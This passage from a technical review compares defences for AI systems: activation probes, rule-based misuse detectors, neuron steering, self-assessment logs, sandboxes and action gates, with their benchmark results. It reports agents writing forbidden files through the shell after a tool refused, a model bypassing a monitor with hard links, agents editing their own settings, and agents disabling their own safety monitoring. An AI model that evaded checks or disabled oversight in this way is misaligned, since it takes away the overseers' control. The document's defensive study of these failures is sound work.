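| Harmful single requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless single requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

In one simulated session, a user presented destroying a company's billing records as routine offboarding. The probe flagged both the request and the model's reasoning before the command, and Kimi flagged neither. But the probe had an advantage in the agent sessions because the same automated judge had labelled both its training data and the test data. Kimi raised fewer false alarms on single requests and coding sessions.

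Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had worked on Beam without the probe. With the probe, the share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, but 16 of the 88 harmful goals still had at least one such success, down from 77. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, and barrier steering's results show that a fixed test like this can reveal little about adaptive attacks.

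With 64 users, the probe lowered the server's output by 4.8 per cent when it shared a GPU with the model and by 0.6 per cent when it had its own GPU. The server sent each token to the user only after the probe had scored it.

### Rules over named elements

Most probes give a single score for harm, which doesn't explain why the software blocked an exchange. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, trained a small network to detect 23 "cognitive elements" in a model's activations, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing payment tools. Operators write rules over these elements. The rule against phishing is

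$$\text{create content} \land (\text{tell someone to click} \lor \text{tell someone to provide something} \lor \text{personal information})$$

∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". In the experiments, an element usually counted as present once it had appeared anywhere in the conversation. When a rule fires, the operator can see which elements and words triggered it, and can change the rule without retraining the network.

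Readable rules also let people catch some mistakes before deployment. An auditor could see from reading the phishing rule that it would match any newsletter that includes an instruction to click a link. Nobody could find a similar flaw by reading the numbers in a steering vector.

The table gives averages over nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of misuse caught and the percentage of harmless conversations left alone.

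| Detector | Reads | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Activations | 96% | Under 1% |
| One activation classifier per kind of misuse | Activations | 92% | 7% |
| CAST | Activations | 59% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Text | 93% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Text | 69% | 0% |
| Google's Perspective | Text | 55% | 2% |

These results probably make GAVEL look better than it is. GPT-4.1 generated both its training examples and the test conversations, and one of the nine rules forbids any content about elections, which general moderation tools may not be designed to block. GAVEL's false alarm rates on ordinary conversations from two public collections were 8.8 and 0.8 per cent. The higher rate would be unacceptable in a chatbot that blocked every flagged conversation.

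When Rozenfeld and colleagues diluted harmful conversations with harmless chatter, GAVEL still caught more than 85 per cent of every kind of misuse tested, while GPT-4, acting as a text judge, caught only 12 per cent of conversations that encouraged delusions. The researchers did not test an attacker who tries to get a harmful result without activating the elements in GAVEL's rule. GAVEL added about 0.2 milliseconds per token to a model that took 32 milliseconds per token.

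*AASE* (2026) describes three simpler kinds of probe, for harmful content, prompt injection and company policies. One is trained on matched pairs to keep topic and style from affecting the score. On Gemma-2-9B, the probes separated the two classes perfectly. Across seven models, the prompt injection probe ranked an attack above a harmless case at least 88 per cent of the time. *AASE* also reports a detection rate of 88 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Llama Guard 3, and a check time of 33 milliseconds, compared with 306. Lowering the threshold raises any detector's detection rate, so the higher detection rate is an advantage only if the two systems have similar false alarm rates.

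### Neurons as detectors and as steering vectors

A study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, published in November 2026, used the same parts of a model for both detection and steering. Each feedforward step contains thousands of neurons, and neuron $i$ adds

$$a_i(h)\,w_i$$

to the residual stream. Here $a_i(h)$ is how active the neuron is, given the activation $h$, and $w_i$ is a list of numbers fixed in training. To detect something, engineers read $a_i(h)$. To steer, they add $w_i$ themselves. Each neuron is therefore rather like a small conditional steering rule that the model learned in training.

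Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

An example from the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), suggests why a neuron might be better at steering than at detection. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Steering with this neuron has one fairly predictable effect, but using it to detect hacking would raise false alarms about the Bible. More generally, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For conditional steering, this suggests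 that finding a usable direction may be easier than knowing when to apply it.

### What an operator can do with a verdict

| | Text classifier | Activation probe | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt and reply | Activations | Activations |
| Decision | Pass, block or review | Pass, block or review | None, or how far to push |
| Record | Score and flagged text | Score at each token | None, unless the operator logs the trigger |
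| Extra computing | Runs of another model | Very little | Very little |

A filter that makes mistakes can still reduce risk if the operator keeps a record of what it flags, whereas always-on steering produces no flags to record. The attacker described earlier, whose attempts each succeed 1 per cent of the time, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. If the filter flags every failure and the operator closes the account after ten flags, that chance falls to about 10 per cent, unless the attacker can open new accounts.

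*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that exists mainly to produce a record. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it replies, reporting whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, whether it refused, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. On Claude Fable 5, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, this method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. It has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But the assessment comes too late to stop the reply, and it relies on the same model that the attacker has been trying to manipulate.

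A filter can also fail closed, meaning the system withholds the reply if the filter crashes or takes too long. *Undercurrent* (2026) is software that offers this for inline probes, which can halt generation. The operator sets a time limit and chooses whether a failed probe blocks the reply or lets it through. The software's asynchronous probes only observe. If steering code stops running, by contrast, the model keeps producing normal-looking text unless the operator has built a separate check.

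### Filters under the four tests

A text filter is the easiest to apply everywhere, because an operator can send every reply through it, whichever cache or backup model was involved. The operator still has to leave it on, and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap in filtering. Probes share most of steering's difficulties. For example, a server that reuses a cached prompt doesn't recompute the prompt's activations, so a probe has no results for those tokens unless the server saved them earlier.

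No filter fully resists bypass. Like conditional steering, text classifiers and probes depend on a fallible judgement of what a conversation means. A text classifier at least has its own weights, so an attacker has to find a prompt that gets the protected model to comply and also keeps the classifier's score low.

The text classifier's separate weights also help against tampering, because a customer who fine-tunes the protected model doesn't change them. A probe depends on the protected model's activations, so fine-tuning can disrupt it, as it can disrupt a steering vector. The probes in *AASE* worked almost as well after compression to 4 bits, but that doesn't show whether they would withstand deliberate tampering.

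Filters and steering differ most clearly in how much of each can be verified. Nobody can prove that a filter always decides correctly, but it enforces its decision with a comparison followed by a stop, which programmers can verify completely. Steering depends on the rest of the model for enforcement, so programmers can't verify it the same way, and a statistical certificate covers less of the outcome than it would for a filter.

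### Block or steer?

Once a detector has flagged an exchange, the best response depends on the harm at stake and on how often the flags are right. Let $\pi$ be the share of flagged exchanges that are really harmful, $H$ the cost of a harmful answer, and $p_1$ the chance that one gets through despite the steering. Let $B$ be the cost of blocking a harmless answer and $S$ the smaller cost of steering one. If blocking a harmful exchange costs nothing, blocking is better when

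$$\pi\,p_1 H > (1-\pi)(B - S)$$

The left side is the expected harm that steering lets through, and the right side is the extra cost of blocking harmless answers.

Suppose $B = 1$ and $S = 0.2$. For help with a weapon, $H$ might be 10,000 and $p_1$ 5 per cent. Blocking is then better if more than about 0.16 per cent of flags are correct, which allows hundreds of false alarms for each real case. For a dismissive reply to an upset user, $H$ might be 5 and $p_1$ 30 per cent, and blocking is better only if more than about 35 per cent of flags are correct. An adaptive attacker raises $p_1$, which strengthens the case for blocking.

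Blocking a harmful exchange has a downside when the user needs an answer. In Lu and colleagues' case studies, a block would have left distressed users with no reply or a scripted one, whereas the capped models encouraged contact with other people. Similarly, if an assistant is about to lie about a security hole, blocking the lie leaves the user uninformed, but steering might lead the assistant to admit the problem.

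Steering can also have a timing advantage, because it acts before any harmful text exists. A filter that stops a reply at the 200th token may have already let the user read the first 199, unless the server holds tokens back, as Reflection AI's does.

An operator can choose different responses for different flags. GAVEL lets each rule stop the model, substitute a scripted reply or steer the activations, although Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only the detection. For example, an operator could block requests about weapons and steer conversations that seem to be reinforcing a delusion.

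A filter can also run after steering, but it then needs evidence the steering hasn't altered. For example, capping raises any low honesty projection to the floor, so a probe that reads the projection immediately afterwards will never detect a value below the floor, even if the model then lies. The probe should read an earlier layer that the steering hasn't affected, or a text classifier should check the finished answer.

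## How does steering compare with sandboxes and checks on actions?

A filter can stop a reply, but an AI agent can do damage without writing anything a user reads, for example by uploading a file or emptying an account. These effects happen outside the model, so engineers can control them there too. A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach, whatever it tries. An action gate checks each action the agent proposes within those limits and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. Agents with real permissions usually need both, because an agent can still misuse what its sandbox lets it reach.

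### One upload, from proposal to effect

Suppose a coding agent has access to a confidential list of a company's servers and a harmless status report. It may read the list and upload the report to GitHub, but it must not upload the list. In an example from Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, the agent proposes three commands:

1. Upload the report.
2. Copy the server list over the report.
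3. Upload the report.

The two uploads are the same command, character for character, but only the one before the copy is safe.

Tether runs each command in a throwaway sandbox, a temporary layer over the real file system. The upload that follows the copy goes through these steps:

- The command opens the report, reads it and tries to send the contents to GitHub. A local proxy holds the request.
- Tracing software records the command's system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system's kernel. Tether translates them into an abstract action: upload this file to this destination.
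- The policy engine looks up the file's label. The label used to be Public, but the engine changed it to Sensitive when the agent copied the server list over the file.
- The policy allows uploads only of Public files, so the engine refuses. Tether drops the request and discards the temporary layer.

If $\sigma(x)$ is the label of file $x$ and $\sqsubseteq$ means "no more restricted than", the rule is

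$$\text{allow upload of } x \iff \sigma(x) \sqsubseteq \text{Public}$$

This rule doesn't use the activation $h$, which every steering formula depends on. Activations affect which command the model proposes, but once the model proposes this upload, the engine returns the same decision whether the model is honest, jailbroken, backdoored or mistaken. An attacker with a perfect jailbreak controls what the model proposes but still has to find a proposal that the rule allows.

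### Commands that hide their effects

A check on actions covers only the routes where engineers place it. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents, including Google's Gemini CLI, whose file-writing tool refuses to write outside the working folder. That check worked, but it protected only the file tool, not the whole process. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used the shell to write the forbidden file, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

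Tether observes system calls because reading a shell command before it runs doesn't show what a Python script started by that command will do. This loses some precision. Tracing shows that a program read one file and then wrote another, but not whether the written data came from the first file, so Tether assumes that it did. A search through a folder counts as reading every secret file it opens, even if the results contain nothing secret.

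Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 per cent. They also tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. It caught 91.6 per cent of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs. When they gave Auto Mode Tether's policy, it wrongly blocked only 3.5 per cent of the harmless runs, but it caught only 89.2 per cent of the attacks because it applied the list of permitted destinations inconsistently.

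Despite the perfect score, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.9 per cent, even if the 344 attacks were independent tests. The scope also excludes background processes and databases, which Tether can only block outright. In 28 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22 per cent in the other, someone would have to read the content to judge the agent's behaviour, for example when it makes a malicious change to code it has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on the benchmarks' own runs, so false alarms would probably be more common elsewhere.

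Replayed agents can't adapt to the monitor, so Sistla and colleagues separately told a language model to get around Tether in a small test environment. The model succeeded 40 per cent of the time against an early version and never against the third. One bypass used hard links, which give the same file a second name. Programmers could find the cause of each bypass and fix it, but when a prompt defeats a steering vector, there is rarely a line of code to correct.

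### Effects that can wait

Some actions look harmful only once you see what happens later. Suppose an online guide tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent commits code, and this hook steals the user's private key. A gate that blocked all hooks would disrupt ordinary work, because many projects use them.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can postpone the decision. The monitor writes the hook to a copy of the folder that only the agent can use, and the agent carries on. When the agent commits its code, the hook runs and tries to send the key, which the policy forbids. An "oracle", by default another language model, reviews this evidence and discards the hook before it reaches the real folder. Kairos is thus a practical system similar to the edit automaton. But if the agent needs the answer to a request before it can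 continue, the oracle has to decide at once.

The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and its files, network traffic and terminal pass through the monitor. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that, however the agent behaves, every effect passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. They call this confinement. Releasing only the right effects is a separate problem, authorisation, for which they offer measurements instead of a guarantee.

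On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, Kairos cut attack success from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 85.1 per cent of tasks with Kairos and 82.7 per cent without it. When the monitor refused everything it would normally have passed to the oracle, attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of tasks. The security therefore came from the written policy, while the oracle let the agent complete more tasks.

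An adaptive attacker who could rewrite each injection over six rounds succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases, compared with 52.4 per cent against an undefended agent. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated that instruction as permission for whatever the document said. Holding effects also lowered task completion on a benchmark of open-ended tasks. The agent completed 37.1 per cent of them under attack, compared with 55.5 per cent without a defence, because later steps often needed an effect that Kairos was still holding.

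These benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to them through an adapter. The tests evaluate Kairos's decisions about what to release, but not whether an agent could escape the microVM.

### Rules that someone has to write

An action gate also needs a policy, and a small omission in that policy can leave a large security gap. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that should send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. Before the email tool runs, the policy engine checks that the body came from the step that removes private fields, that the address matches the one in a designated directory, and that the agent hasn't already used its one attempt. A failed attempt also counts, so the engine blocks a retry prompted by an injected instruction.

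An earlier version of the policy required only that the body be public, so the agent could have sent Alice any unrelated public text. Requiring the body to come from the privacy step closes this gap but leaves another, because an attacker's text can go through the same step. Closing that gap requires a further rule about where the step's input came from. The engine enforced every version correctly, but it can enforce only the rules the policy contains.

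Revising a policy is risky too, because a change that seems only to loosen it can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden action. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B, a second allows a single deletion of file A, and an administrator widens the first to cover either file. The engine counts each deletion against the first permission that fits. If the agent deletes A first, that uses up the wider permission, so the agent can no longer delete B but can delete A again.

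Agenra can check whether a revision keeps existing workflows intact. Of 51 test revisions, it certified all 21 that did and none of the 30 that didn't. The check does not cover safety. For example, raising Alice's limit to two emails preserves every workflow but permits the second email that the policy was meant to prevent.

Policies for general-purpose agents are longer. Tether's benchmark policy has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took around five years to develop. Steering has an advantage for traits such as honesty, because engineers can collect examples of honest answers without defining honesty as a rule.

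### What the proofs leave trusted

Tether and Agenra both use Lean, a programming language whose small proof checker verifies each step of a proof. Sistla and colleagues proved, for instance, that adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal, and that under their benchmark policy no sequence of allowed actions, however long, brings data labelled Secret into the agent's context. The proofs concern abstract actions. If the tracing software misses a system call, the engine correctly applies its rules to the wrong action. They tested the link between system calls and abstract actions with randomly generated workflows but did not prove it.

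*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) has all three properties Anderson required. ARM is a proxy between an agent and its tool server. It runs in a separate process, applies four layers of fixed rules and has about 910 lines of enforcement code. But mediation is complete only if the operator routes every tool call through the proxy, and Chinaei acknowledges that code alone can't ensure this. An agent that also had an ordinary shell could bypass the proxy.

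| System | Where it checks | What the guarantee covers | What stays trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | System calls inside a sandbox | Policy logic and seven safety rules, proved in Lean | Kernel, tracing, temporary file layer, proxy, translation into actions, Lean |
| Agenra | Each tool call before it runs | Engine and policy revisions, proved in Lean for one call at a time | Python layer, data labels, tools, human reviewers |
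| Kairos | The edge of a virtual machine | Confinement, argued from the design | Host, virtual machine, monitor, and the model provider's honesty |
| ARM | A proxy before the tool server | Mediation, if the operator deploys it correctly | Proxy, trust labels, routing of every call |

Several of these trusted parts are large. A modern operating system's kernel, for example, has far more code than the one that Anderson's panel thought too big to analyse. But none of the four guarantees depends on how the language model responds to a prompt, whereas any guarantee about a steered model's behaviour would.

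### What happens after a refusal

Blocking an action can reveal information. In Chinaei's main example, an agent under an attacker's influence tries to read a system's password file, and the gate blocks the attempt. The agent then emails the attacker that the file exists. No protected data has left the file, so a monitor that tracks only data detects no violation.

ARM links each refusal to the agent's next tool call and blocks that call too. This stops the email, but it would miss an agent that made a few other calls first. As Chinaei presents the algorithm, each block also appears to trigger another, because ARM records it as a new refusal and links it to the next call. One refusal could then end all useful work. The experiment wouldn't reveal this problem, because Chinaei tested three hand-built scenarios without a language model and does not report a false alarm rate.

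Ray ran a live agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes in each condition instead of replaying recorded runs, because refusals change what an agent tries next. The gates used small language models as judges.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Light gate | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Heavy gate | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The heavy gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of calls to do so. Blocking that share at random would cut attack success to about 1 per cent if each attack needed one particular call and the agent never retried. The judge did better, but much of the protection may have come simply from blocking so many calls. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the heavy gate blocked 85 per cent of calls and cut completed tasks from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The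 light gate's overall effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

An action gate that depends on a poor judge therefore resembles a steering vector applied too strongly, since both get much of their safety by preventing useful work. Kairos avoided this largely because it relied less on its judge. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, its written policy released 83 per cent of effects in harmless AgentDojo runs without consulting the judge.

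### Can the monitor live inside the model?

Many operators write their security rules in the system prompt. In October 2026, Li and colleagues concluded from their study of coding agents that a system prompt can't serve as a reference monitor. The model might not follow a rule written there, so an attacker can bypass it. The rule arrives in the same input as untrusted text, which can override it. Its effect also depends on a neural network, so nobody can verify it. Better wording or more training doesn't remove these problems.

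Steering is better protected than a written instruction, because no prompt can rewrite a vector stored on the server. But a prompt can still counteract the vector's effect or avoid setting off a conditional trigger. Steering also relies on the same neural network as a written rule to carry out the policy, so its effect is just as hard to verify.

Moving the monitor outside the model isn't enough. Li and colleagues found that, in two of the coding agents, the language models that review commands receive text written by the agent they are judging, and one of these reviewers stores its verdict in a file that the agent can edit. With approval prompts switched off, all three agents could edit their own settings files. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says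 its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. This is a good reason to keep enforcement where an agent can't change it.

### Harm done by text alone

An action gate has no action to block when the harm is in the model's answer itself, and Hempel and colleagues exclude such harm from Kairos's scope.

Agenra can ensure that an email goes to Alice, only once, and with a body from the right source, but not that the text is truthful. Steering and filters therefore still have a role even if the gate on actions is perfect. The table shows how the five defences divide the work.

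| | Activation steering | Text filter | Activation monitor | Action gate | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every model run if the server is set up correctly, but not every behaviour | All text that the operator sends through it | Every model run, except where cached prompts leave gaps | Actions on the routes it guards | All access to files, programs and networks |
| Resistance to bypass | Weak against many adaptive prompts | Better, but some jailbreaks work | Depends on a fallible probe | Strong for exact rules, weaker where a judge decides | Strong, barring flaws in the isolation |
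| Resistance to tampering | Fine-tuning can change its effect | Fine-tuning the model leaves it intact | Fine-tuning can disrupt it | Strong if the agent can't reach it | Strong if the agent can't reach its settings |
| Verifiability | The code, but not the resulting behaviour | The blocking step, but not the judgement | The blocking step, but not the judgement | Exact rules, given the trusted parts | The access rules, given a trusted kernel or virtual machine |
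| Harms it can address | Dishonesty, coldness, drift in character | Dangerous instructions, recognisable misuse | Misuse that shows in activations, including in long agent sessions | Forbidden payments, uploads and deletions | Damage outside the permitted area |
| Harms it can't reliably address | Breaches of exact rules, such as spending caps | Harmful actions described in innocent text | Harms unlike its training examples | Lies, bad advice, sabotage within permitted actions | Misuse of access that the agent needs |
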